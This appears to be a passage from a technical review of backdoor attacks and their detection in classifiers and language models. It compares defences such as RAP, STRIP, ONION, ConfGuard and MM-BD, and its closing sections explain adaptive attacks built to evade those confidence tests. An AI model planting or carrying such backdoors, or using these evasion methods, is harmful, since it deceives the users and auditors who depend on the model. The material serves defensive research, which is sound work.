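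Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable word exists under certain conditions. They assume that any negative review can move a distance $b$ in embedding space without the model calling it "positive". If the trigger works on every text that the model doesn't call positive, it also works on all these neighbours, so the probability of "positive" on a triggered review can't fall steeply within that distance. They show that its slope is at most $a/b$, where $a$ is the highest probability on triggered texts minus 1/4. A change of size σ then lowers the probability by at most $2a\sigma/b$.

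For example, if $a$ is 0.74, $b$ is 1 and σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.074. A word of that size would separate the two groups perfectly if it lowered the probability by at least 0.1 on every clean positive review. The proof assumes that the probability is roughly linear over the distance $b$, which may not be true of a deep network. Yang and colleagues don't estimate these quantities for BERT, and the evidence that such words exist comes from their experiments.

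### RAP against STRIP and ONION

Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP and ONION, a defence that looks for words that don't fit. ONION uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a text. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. If deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from 120 to 40, "cf" is a likely trigger. ONION removes such words before the text reaches the classifier. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) instead uses the change in perplexity as a suspicion score for the whole text. Neither version uses the classifier's confidence to choose suspicious words, so ONION is a useful comparison for the tests that do.

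The experiments covered three sets of reviews, with "positive" as the target class, and two sets of online comments (Twitter and Jigsaw), with "inoffensive" as the target. The attacker used one of three triggers: a single rare word, a natural-sounding sentence, or a rare word whose embedding was the only part of the model changed. Each attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered texts. The table shows the share of triggered texts that each defence missed when its threshold was set to reject about 1% of clean validation texts.

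| Data | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentence | 27.78% | 99.23% | 1.35% |
| IMDB | rare word | 3.88% | 7.72% | 0.20% |
| IMDB | embedding only | 1.12% | 6.58% | 0.52% |
| Yelp | sentence | 31.02% | 99.53% | 0.07% |
| Yelp | rare word | 31.38% | 3.46% | 0.00% |
| Yelp | embedding only | 48.01% | 3.62% | 0.02% |
| Amazon | sentence | 1.37% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Amazon | rare word | 5.08% | 4.76% | 0.01% |
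| Amazon | embedding only | 23.04% | 5.36% | 0.07% |
| Twitter | sentence | 29.85% | 93.58% | 0.03% |
| Twitter | rare word | 10.75% | 52.20% | 0.00% |
| Twitter | embedding only | 87.89% | 55.90% | 0.18% |
| Jigsaw | sentence | 82.81% | 98.68% | 0.08% |
| Jigsaw | rare word | 72.84% | 27.66% | 0.00% |
| Jigsaw | embedding only | 68.82% | 27.23% | 9.67% |

RAP had the lowest miss rate in every row, averaging 0.8%, compared with 35% for STRIP and 46% for ONION. STRIP missed fewer triggered texts than RAP against the embedding attack on IMDB when the defenders accepted a false rejection rate of 3% or 5%, but both methods missed less than 0.5% at those rates.

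Yang and colleagues attribute STRIP's poor results to the short triggers, which replacement can remove. They also gave STRIP an advantage by reporting its results at the best replacement ratio for each attack and dataset. These ratios ranged from 5% to 70%, and a real defender couldn't choose among them without triggered examples.

ONION almost always missed the trigger sentences, because a fluent sentence doesn't raise perplexity much. It also did worse on offensive comments than on reviews. Insults are often rare words, so ONION tends to delete them along with the trigger. The remaining text really is inoffensive, so the prediction stays "inoffensive" and ONION misses the attack. Stricter filtering can make this problem worse. With the rare-word trigger on IMDB, raising the false rejection rate from 1% to 5% increased ONION's miss rate from 7.7% to 10.1%, perhaps because it deleted more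 opinion words.

The methods differ just as much in how much computation they need. RAP needs two predictions per text. STRIP needed 21 here because Yang and colleagues reduced the number of copies to 20. ONION needs one prediction, plus a perplexity calculation for the full text and for each deletion, or more than 200 perplexity calculations for a typical IMDB review.

RAP also worked after a user fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data, with $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{up}}$ reduced to 0.05 and 0.2. In six tests at the 1% setting, it missed 0% to 8.9% of triggered texts, while STRIP missed 11% to 71%.

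RAP needs access to the model's embeddings, so a customer who can only submit texts can't use it. It also protects one class at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure for each class if the defender doesn't know which one to protect. They expect attackers to respond by making clean texts as stable as triggered ones.

### Collapse in tasks the attacker never chose

RAP's results show that confidence on triggered texts is stable in the task the attacker targeted. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined what the trigger does in other tasks, which matters because many users download a general language model and adapt it to their own purposes. Zhang and colleagues backdoored four such models, including BERT and GPT-2, on film review classification. They poisoned 1% of the training reviews by replacing the first word with a trigger such as "Trump"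 and giving the review the target label. Then they removed the final classification layers, froze the rest of each model, and trained new final layers on clean data for unrelated tasks.

The new tasks had no target class, but the trigger still changed the predictions. One task was to sort texts from DBPedia into 14 categories, such as companies, films and plants. A new classifier built on a version of BERT that had learned to label reviews containing "Trump" as negative assigned 6.09% of clean texts to "Animal". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the first word of each text with "Trump", the classifier assigned 99.88% to "Animal".

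They measured the change with the KL divergence between the shares of texts in each category with and without the trigger. (The KL divergence in the section on calibration compared two models' probabilities on individual inputs.) In this case it was 2.79, nearly all of which comes from "Animal":

$$0.9988 \times \ln\frac{0.9988}{0.0609} \approx 2.79.$$

The collapse was less complete when the attacker's label was "positive" instead, with a divergence of 0.96. The largest category then held 19.24% of the clean texts. If all the triggered texts had gone into one category, the divergence would have been at least ln(1/0.1924), or 1.65, so they must have fallen into more than one. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency towards a single class when the models sorted news by topic, predicted gender and judged grammar. They also developed a training method that lets an attacker reduce these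 side effects while keeping the backdoor.

These results are indirect evidence for saturation, because Zhang and colleagues counted predicted labels and didn't report probabilities. With 14 categories, a classifier that gave "Animal" a probability of only 8% on every triggered text could produce the same count as one that gave it 99.9%.

The counts show that the trigger outweighs the rest of the text, even when nobody has trained the final layers to associate it with a label. In the attacker's own task, near-certainty could come entirely from final layers fitted to the target label. The DBPedia result suggests that the backdoor also changes the model's internal representation of the text, so that later layers receive similar inputs for very different texts. Those layers return a saturated prediction only if they produce a large enough margin. Average confidence or prediction entropy on the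 triggered texts would show whether they do.

### Runs of confident tokens

A model that writes text produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of backdoors in these probabilities. The attacks they studied make the model write a fixed sentence, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious script.

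Wang and colleagues observed that backdoored models generated the attacker's sentences with very high confidence in each successive token, a pattern they call *sequence lock*. They attribute it to repetition. With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes over the data, the model is trained on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. They cite an earlier study in which a language model was very likely to reproduce text that had appeared 359 times in its training data.

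ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose top probability exceeds 0.99 and raises an alarm when the count exceeds 10. Any token at or below 0.99 resets the count to zero. If a clean answer begins with eight tokens above 0.99, then has one at 0.62 where several words would fit, then five more above 0.99, its longest run is eight, so it passes. If a triggered answer contains a run of tokens at 0.999, ConfGuard stops the model at the 11th token in that run.

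Requiring every token to be confident works better than averaging. Ten tokens, nine with probability 0.9999 and one with 0.92, have a joint probability of about 0.92. Ten tokens at 0.99 have a lower joint probability, 0.90, so a joint-probability test that flags them would also flag the first ten. ConfGuard would not, because its count resets at the 0.92 token. When Wang and colleagues replaced the count with perplexity over the same window, the detection rate hardly changed on two of three datasets and rose on the third, but the average false alarm rate rose on all three, in one case from 1.65% to 5.21%.

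They fine-tuned three open models with five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a particular sentence structure and the style of Shakespeare. SIQA and CQA are sets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense, and UltraChat is a collection of conversations. The table gives the average detection rate over the five triggers, then the average false alarm rate, for the case where the attacker's sentence is the malicious command.

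| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.43% / 1.65% | 99.30% / 5.27% | 97.00% / 7.77% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.79% / 9.42% | 99.66% / 3.79% | 97.74% / 8.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.69% / 1.44% | 98.79% / 6.02% | 94.06% / 18.58% |

With Llama on SIQA, ConfGuard detected over 97% of triggered outputs for every trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 8% of clean inputs. The detection rates count only outputs that contain the attacker's full sentence, so they leave out triggered inputs where the attack failed.

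The test takes almost no extra time because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. It increased average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, while ONION doubled it. It needs only the top probability for each token, which many commercial services provide, so even a customer without access to the model itself could run it.

*When Backdoors Speak* found lower confidence on triggered film reviews, but it measured the probability of a sentiment judgement, while ConfGuard looks for a long sentence that the model was trained on thousands of times. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a language model can be less certain than usual about a triggered label and still generate a memorized command with near-certainty.

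### Where clean text is predictable too

ConfGuard raises false alarms when a model is also very confident about ordinary answers. As a rough illustration, suppose the model's confidence in each clean token independently has the same chance of exceeding 0.99. If that chance is 0.5, a given series of 11 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.05% of the time. The false alarm rate rises to 8.6% if the chance is 0.8 and to 31% if it is 0.9.

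Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen CQA or similar questions before they fine-tuned it, which would explain its high confidence and the false alarm rate of 18.58%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for the same model and dataset varied with the attack. It was 3.30% when the trigger was a sentence structure and 25.26% when it was a rare word. With the rare word, it rose to 60.12% when the attacker's sentence advertised a website instead of giving a command. On SIQA, DeepSeek's rate was 47.25% for the rare word and the advertisement but about 1% for some other combinations.

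Every version of a model would have had the same earlier exposure to the questions, so these differences must come from the fine-tuning. The choice of trigger and target sentence may affect how confident the model becomes on clean text, or the training runs may vary by chance. Repeated runs with the same attack would help separate the two explanations.

The argument from repetition also applies to some clean text. Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer multiple-choice questions with "The answer is", followed by the chosen option. In their example with 10,000 training examples and three passes, those three words would appear 27,000 times, far more often than the attacker's sentence. The model would probably learn to predict them with near-certainty too. Short stock phrases don't cause an alarm because ConfGuard requires 11 confident tokens in a row, but longer standard passages,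 such as legal notices, might.

Detection also depends on the amount of poison. At the 10% poisoning rate, the attacker's sentence appeared about 10,000 times in training on SIQA, 4,000 times on UltraChat and 1,900 times on CQA, where detection was weakest for all three models. When Wang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on CQA, detection fell further. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* likewise found that detectors had more trouble when backdoor training was unusually conservative, and also when it was unusually aggressive.

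A literature search found no independent evaluation of ConfGuard. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tests several other detectors on generated text, but not ConfGuard. Its own method measures agreement between two models instead of confidence. Many services speed up a large model by letting a small one propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a trigger makes the large model write the attacker's text, it rejects more of the proposals. The method had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 against four kinds of backdoor, and 1.000 when the ordinary prompts were school mathematics problems. Predictable answers cause false alarms in ConfGuard, but they improve this method because two clean models agree on them.

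Wen and colleagues also tested ONION as a detector for these models. Its AUROC was 0.794 for a rare-word trigger and 0.502 for a trigger that depends on context, such as a date. For a trigger based on sentence structure it was 0.226, so ONION usually gave clean prompts higher suspicion scores than triggered ones.

Every detector tested performed poorly on one backdoor, which made the model promote a brand in conversations about technology without using any fixed wording. The backdoor worked on 44% of the relevant prompts. SpecGuard's AUROC fell to 0.572, ONION's was 0.51, and the best of the others reached 0.66. ConfGuard would probably perform poorly too, because the model words its advertisement differently each time and so has no fixed sentence to memorize.

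## Auditing a finished model without triggered inputs

Someone who downloads a classifier may want to check it for a backdoor before any triggered input arrives. Clean images are unlikely to reveal one, but the auditor can also test the model on artificial inputs. If a trigger has made the model overconfident in one class, an automated search may find inputs that produce the same overconfidence, even if they look like noise to a person.

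MM-BD runs such a search. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ConfGuard, proposed this detector alongside their theory of large margins. It requires the model's weights, but not clean images, knowledge of the trigger or a clean model for comparison.

### Searching for the largest margin

For each class $c$, MM-BD estimates the largest logit margin that any valid image can produce:

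$$r_c = \max_{\mathbf{x}} \Big[ g_c(\mathbf{x}) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(\mathbf{x}) \Big],$$

where $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and every pixel of $\mathbf{x}$ lies between 0 and 1. The search has four steps:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the margin, and move all the pixels in the direction that raises it.
3. Clip any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat until the margin almost stops growing.
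4. Run the search from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin.

Wang and colleagues search for inputs that maximize each class's margin directly, which gave reasonably large values for most classes. Searching for high confidence would probably give close to 100% for every class. Maximizing one class's logit can also raise the logit of a similar class. In a clean Tiny ImageNet model, raising the logit for "plunger" raised the logit for "drumstick" almost as much, so the margin stayed small. If many classes have a lookalike, a class without one can seem abnormal.

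### A ten-class example

MM-BD sets aside the class with the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, and fits a gamma distribution to the others. This is a skewed bell curve that allows only positive values, and it serves as the *null distribution*, the range of margins to expect from classes without a backdoor. With $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $H_0(r)$ is the share of the null distribution below $r$. MM-BD raises an alarm if $p$ is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

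Suppose the nine smaller margins are 14, 15, 18, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 27, which have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. For a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the result depends on the tenth margin as follows.

| Largest margin | Chance that one draw from the null exceeds it | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% | 0.11 | no alarm |
| 40 | 0.0035% | 0.0003 | alarm |

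The largest of nine draws would exceed a margin of 30 in 11% of cases, although a single draw would rarely be that large. The alarm threshold is about 32.

This procedure makes a clean model look slightly more suspicious than it should. MM-BD leaves the largest margin out of the fit even when there is no backdoor, so it fits the null distribution to the smallest nine of ten margins, which makes the distribution too low and too narrow. The exact exponent for the largest of $K$ draws is also $K$ rather than $K-1$, although with ten classes this correction only raises the p-value in the first row from 0.11 to 0.12.

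### Detection rates and false alarms

The table gives detection rates from Wang and colleagues, who counted a detection as correct only if MM-BD also identified the right target class. An attack with one source class works only on images from that class, while the CIFAR-100 and GTSRB attacks work on images from every class except the target.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
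|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 86.7% | 90.0% | 60%* | 73.3% |
| One brightened pixel | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets patch of random noise | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100%* |
| Patch of a single colour | 76.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended patch | 86.7% | 100% | 100%* | 100% |

Each rate comes from 30 models, or from ten where marked with an asterisk. MM-BD wrongly flagged 13.3% of clean CIFAR-10 models, 10% of clean GTSRB models and no clean CIFAR-100 models. On Tiny ImageNet, it found nine of ten BadNets backdoors and flagged none of ten clean models.

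Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, found more than 93% of the BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 but only about 35% of those with a blended patch. It also flagged 43% of the clean models. MM-BD doesn't assume any particular kind of trigger, which probably explains why its results vary less between attacks. It took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

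MM-BD found all ten WaNet backdoors and eight of the ten backdoors whose trigger differed for each image. Against a clean-label attack, detection rose with the attack's success rate, from one model in ten at 11% success to ten in ten at 94%. MM-BD also detected all five models trained with differential privacy. Their margins were much smaller for every class, so the target class still stood out. But these models had a clean accuracy of only 58%, so few people would use them.

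The 5% threshold should produce false alarms on about 5% of clean models, but the CIFAR-10 rate was more than twice that. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a distribution from nine margins. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, stricter thresholds produced fewer false alarms but also detected fewer backdoored models.

| p-value threshold | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
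|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 11.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.005 | 82.3% | 0% |

The false alarm rate in the first row should match the 13.3% above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the test used the same 30 clean models, the 0% in the last row is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 10%.

As with STRIP, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If ten of 1,000 downloaded CIFAR-10 models have a backdoor, the standard threshold would catch about nine of them and flag about 130 clean ones.

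The MM-BD test also needs some classes that are not backdoor targets. In an "all-to-all" attack, every class is the target for images from some other class, so no normal margins remain for estimating the null distribution. The margins were still abnormally large in ten models with this backdoor, and a threshold based on clean models separated them from clean models almost perfectly. However, MM-BD was designed to work without clean models for reference.

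### Membrane potential in spiking networks

Some networks don't provide logits. In a spiking neural network, each neuron accumulates input in its *membrane potential* and emits a spike when this passes a threshold. The network usually outputs a firing rate for each class, which is the share of time steps on which that class's neurons spike. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the margin search to these networks.

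Li and colleagues first compared a clean model with a backdoored one on clean recordings of hand gestures. The firing rates were similar, but the backdoored model had a much higher membrane potential for the target class. A backdoor can evidently push a neuron closer to its threshold without making it spike noticeably more often. They therefore average the membrane potential over time and, for each class, search for the input that maximizes the class's margin on this average. The outlier test is almost the same as in MM-BD.

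The method was tested on three datasets from cameras that record changes in brightness instead of ordinary frames. For each dataset, ten clean models were trained, along with ten backdoored models for each of three attacks. The attacks used a fixed trigger, a moving trigger and a trigger generated separately for each input.

| Dataset | Backdoored models detected, membrane potential | Clean models flagged, membrane potential | Backdoored models detected, firing rate | Clean models flagged, firing rate |
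|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture | 30 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 30 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| N-Caltech101 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 14 of 30 | 2 of 10 |

The firing-rate columns show MM-BD run with firing rates in place of logits. Choosing the right internal quantity made a large difference. But the false alarm rate is uncertain because there were only ten clean models per dataset, and a second table in the paper gives two false alarms for the gesture models instead of one. All the attacks succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, so the results don't show how the method handles weaker backdoors.

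### A confidence search that starts inside the network

An auditor with a few clean images can start the search from realistic features instead of random pixels. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, did this in the Rayan AI Contest. Contestants had to classify each image model as clean or backdoored using only the model itself and a clean sample equal to 1% of its training data.

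The method passes clean images through the first block of an 18-layer network, then adjusts the resulting features to maximize the model's confidence in each class. The final score subtracts a penalty for activating other classes, so it resembles a margin. Nafisi and colleagues tried every layer and found that this early one exposed the target class best.

They then fit an exponential distribution to all the scores except the highest, and flag the model if the highest has a p-value below 0.08. They chose this distribution because it separated clean and backdoored models better than the alternatives they tried. An exponential distribution that starts at zero has 8% of its values above 2.5 times its mean. In the ten-class example, the highest score would have to exceed about 50 for the model to be flagged, compared with about 32 under the gamma distribution.

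Their entry classified 78% of the contest's private test models correctly and came second, one percentage point behind the winner. They report that MM-BD reached about 60%. Neither figure separates missed backdoors from false alarms. If half the models had a backdoor, 78% accuracy could mean catching 78% of the backdoored models and flagging 22% of the clean ones, or catching 60% and flagging 4%.

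### Random probes for the classification head

Most image classifiers have a large *backbone* that turns an image into a list of features, and a small *head* that turns the features into logits. HTell, the method in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), feeds random lists of features directly into the head, so it needs no search. If the backdoor has enlarged the region that the head assigns to the target class, that class should receive an unusually large share of the probability.

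For most network designs, the score is the average probability of each class over $N$ random probes:

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}.$$

Suppose a three-class head gives class B probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on four probes. The average is 0.65, compared with 0.33 for an even split across the classes, so HTell would flag B at a threshold of 0.5. Unlike the random-noise test by Zhang and colleagues, HTell skips the backbone and compares classes.

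The random features have to resemble the ones the head normally receives. For an 18-layer ResNet, whose features can't be negative, HTell detected 99.1% of backdoored models with random features drawn evenly between 0 and 1, but only 81.3% with features drawn from a normal distribution around zero. For PreactResNet18, the normal distribution worked better, with a detection rate of 98.1% compared with 57.1% for the even one.

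Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, covering four image datasets and many network designs. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, while MM-BD needed at least an hour and a half for a large vision transformer.

These rates depend on more information than MM-BD requires. Although HTell uses no images from the suspect model's task, Yu and colleagues set its thresholds using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. To audit a new design, an auditor would first have to train a similar collection. Without a threshold, HTell can still rank models by how suspicious they are, and this worked well even when half the models had backdoors.

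Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not produce one dominant class, so for these Yu and colleagues compared the whole pattern of class scores with the average pattern from known clean models. This version of the test detected 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors and flagged three of 30 clean models.

### Why MM-BD did worse in later tests

Yu and colleagues tested MM-BD on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. It detected 35.1% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 31.9% and 26%, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a model had a backdoor.

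The wider range of attacks and designs explains only part of the gap. When Yu and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 with simple patches, it detected 25% of backdoored 18-layer ResNets, while Wang and colleagues had detected at least 90% of BadNets backdoors with the same design and dataset. The two teams trained their models with different optimizers, and Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data instead of about 1%. The patch's appearance also mattered. Across four designs, MM-BD detected every backdoor with one patch but only four of 20 with another.

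Yu's team had an interest in showing that its method was better, but it retuned MM-BD's threshold for each dataset and design. The contest result of about 60% also suggests that the original rates don't transfer well. The linear argument that a trigger contributes at least 2τ to the margin doesn't rule out poor transfer, because it sets no upper limit on the other classes' margins.

### How training intensity affects detection

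An attacker who trains the model can change how strongly it learns the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* tested three levels of training on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, using film reviews (SST-2) and hate speech (HSOL).

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | attack success reached 70% |
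| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes over the data |

The study used three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS perform *trigger inversion*, a search for words that would make the model return a chosen class. The third, a *meta-classifier*, learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights, such as the average and maximum in each layer. It was trained on 100 other models, half of them backdoored with typical settings.

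All three detectors had done fairly well on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, a US government programme that runs backdoor-detection competitions. Half of the models had backdoors. PICCOLO detected 81% of these and flagged 4% of the clean models. DBS detected 69% and flagged 17% of the clean models, while the meta-classifier detected 69% and flagged no clean ones. TrojAI's wider collection of 420 language models used 197 different trigger phrases, but its learning rates ranged only from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and its poisoning rates only from 1% to 10%.

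Outside those typical settings, detection often got much worse. The study compared training levels in 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them, and aggressive training also did so in 12. On hate speech, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. On film reviews, PICCOLO's detection rate was close to zero even with moderate training.

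In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training. A search that finds the right trigger may therefore dismiss it because the model's confidence seems too low. But the second figure is hard to reconcile with a 70% success rate. With two classes, every successful prediction has a loss below 0.7, so the failures would have to average at least 15. Aggressive training instead made the loss nearly flat around the trigger, which left little to guide the search.

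The study didn't include a margin test. MM-BD as designed couldn't have run on these models, because it searches by adjusting continuous pixel values and words are discrete. Wang and colleagues suggest other search methods for text, but with only two classes, MM-BD would also have to estimate its null distribution from a single margin.

The lesson about conservative training should still apply to margins. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a confidence of 55% and a margin of about 0.2, which wouldn't stand out if other classes can reach much larger margins. Aggressive training should increase the target's margin but could also make the peak harder to find.

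The closest direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who varied the poisoning rate in CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers. For each design, they tested 16 backdoored models at each poisoning rate and 20 clean models.

| Network | MM-BD, detected at 1%, 5%, 10% | MM-BD, clean models flagged | HTell, detected at 1%, 5%, 10% | HTell, clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5, 4, 1 | 3 | 14, 15, 16 | 0 |
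| ResNet-34 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 | 16, 16, 16 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 11, 9 | 19 | 13, 15, 16 | 0 |

HTell did slightly worse at low poisoning rates. MM-BD showed no consistent trend, and its detections on ResNet-50 are weak evidence of backdoors because it also flagged almost every clean model. The test varied only the poisoning rate, so it leaves open how learning rate and training length affect both methods.

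### Abnormal margins without an attacker

An alarm means the model favours one class unusually strongly, which can happen without tampering. Wang and colleagues trained clean models on part of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in each class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but gave false alarms when the imbalance was severe. A common remedy is to sample the smaller classes more often during training, but an auditor usually can't tell whether the supplier did this.

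Poisoning also adds examples to the target class, so Wang and colleagues tested whether MM-BD detects the trigger or only the class imbalance. They trained a backdoored model on a dataset with 4,000 examples in every class, including the poisoned ones. MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the trigger alone can produce an abnormal margin.

One clean model was trained with an extra loss term that rewarded a large margin for one class. Its accuracy was normal, but the p-value for its margin was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, lower than that of the backdoored model. A very small p-value is therefore strong evidence of an unusual margin but doesn't reveal its cause. An honest developer would have little reason to add such a term, but ordinary data can have a similar effect. MM-BD flagged two of ten clean models that classify three-dimensional point clouds and detected only seven of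 ten backdoored ones. Earlier work had shown that clean models of this kind can have a natural pattern that works like a trigger.

Li and colleagues encountered the same problem with simple digits, which a spiking network can recognize from a few pixels. Their standard method couldn't distinguish a clean digit model from a backdoored one. Adjusting the search length and the number of starting points raised accuracy to as much as 97%, but an auditor would need models known to be clean or backdoored to choose those settings.

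An auditor can sometimes respond to an alarm without knowing its cause, most simply by using another model. If none is available, Wang and colleagues suggest capping the network's internal activations, using 20 clean images per class to choose the limits. In CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors that worked on images from all nine other classes, this reduced attack success from 99.9% to 1.8% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

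## Attacks that expect a confidence test

Tests such as STRIP and MM-BD check for a class that wins by an unusually large margin, but an attack succeeds if the target class merely ranks first. With ten classes, a probability slightly above 10% can be enough. The table shows four outputs that all count as successful attacks.

| Target's probability | Where the rest goes | Prediction entropy (bits) |
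|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | evenly over nine classes | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | all to one rival | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | evenly over nine classes | 2.24 |
| 0.2 | evenly over nine classes | 3.26 |

STRIP flags only inputs with low entropy scores. In one of the CIFAR-10 models that Gao and colleagues tested, clean images averaged 0.97 bits when blended with other pictures. A triggered image whose blends gave the second output in the table would therefore score about the same as an average clean image. An attacker who knows this has a reason to plant a backdoor that makes the target class only slightly more probable than the next most likely class. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an *adaptive attack*.

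### Triggers that work only on some classes

An attacker can also evade STRIP without lowering the model's confidence, by planting a trigger that works only on images from chosen *source classes*. For example, the model might return the target class only when an image contains both the trigger and a stop sign. Its prediction for such an image can be as confident as in an ordinary attack. When STRIP blends in a different picture, the stop sign becomes weaker and the prediction starts to vary as it would for a clean image.

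Gao and colleagues list such triggers as a limitation of STRIP. In their CIFAR-10 test, the trigger was meant to work on seven classes but not on ships or trucks. It made the model classify 98.2% of images from the seven classes as "horse", along with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The score distributions for clean and triggered images still differed visibly, but a defender without triggered images could not see the difference.

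Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, planted a narrower backdoor that worked on a single class of traffic sign. In one version, the trigger succeeded on 98% of signs from the source class and on only 4.7% of the others. They then gave STRIP an advantage by blending each input only with pictures from the source class. Even so, catching 95% of the triggered signs meant flagging 54.2% of the clean ones. A real defender wouldn't know the source class. If all 43 classes were equally common, only about two in 100 random blends would use a picture from the source class, compared with ten in 100 on CIFAR-10.

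Neural Cleanse, which flags any class whose reconstructed trigger is unusually small, did no better. Across 1,376 models with source-specific backdoors, it identified the real target in only 89 and wrongly flagged 3,096 classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes most defences as ineffective against source-specific triggers.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found the same weakness in malware classifiers. STRIP's AUROC was 0.801 for an ordinary backdoor and below 0.486 for a selective one, which is no better than guessing. But even against the ordinary backdoor, STRIP missed 97% of triggered files when it rejected 3% of clean ones.

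Tests that don't mix in a second picture can do better, as SCALE-UP and MM-BD did against source-specific triggers on CIFAR-10.

Tang and colleagues also proposed a defence that doesn't use confidence. It splits the network's internal representation of each image into a part that identifies the class and a part for variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes the second part varies in the same way in every class. If an attacker has moved stamped stop signs into another class, that class should look like a mixture of two groups with different identities. A statistical test compares this explanation with the simpler one of a single group.

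They report that the method detects source-specific backdoors as well as ordinary ones. It needs a small clean dataset and access to the network's internal representations. They designed it for tasks such as recognizing faces or traffic signs, where the assumption about variation is plausible.

### Changing how the model responds to blends

Gao and colleagues identified a weakness they called *entropy manipulation* in how their own method handles triggers that work on any image. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 model so that its predictions became erratic when a triggered image was blended with another image, which made the scores of clean and triggered images overlap. Without blending, the trigger still succeeded 99.95% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor, while clean accuracy fell from 87.34% to 86.61%.

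They reply that the manipulation also changes the scores of clean images, which a defender can measure. With the ordinary backdoor, these scores averaged 1.11 bits and roughly followed a normal distribution. After the manipulation, they were always above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32, and no longer followed that distribution. At an entropy of 3.0 bits, a blend's most likely class has a probability of at most about 35%. Such high uncertainty about every blend is a reason to distrust the model. The same pattern appeared on traffic signs.

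This check can lead a defender to reject the model, but it doesn't reveal which inputs carry the trigger. The defender also needs some idea of what a normal model's scores look like.

Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who breaks into a computer and overwrites part of a running model in memory. They rejected the earlier manipulation because it made the entropy abnormally high, which was a clue to the attack. Instead, they matched the scores of both clean and triggered images to those the model had produced before the attack. On MNIST, the resulting distributions were nearly identical, so neither STRIP's threshold nor an inspection of the clean scores would reveal the backdoor.

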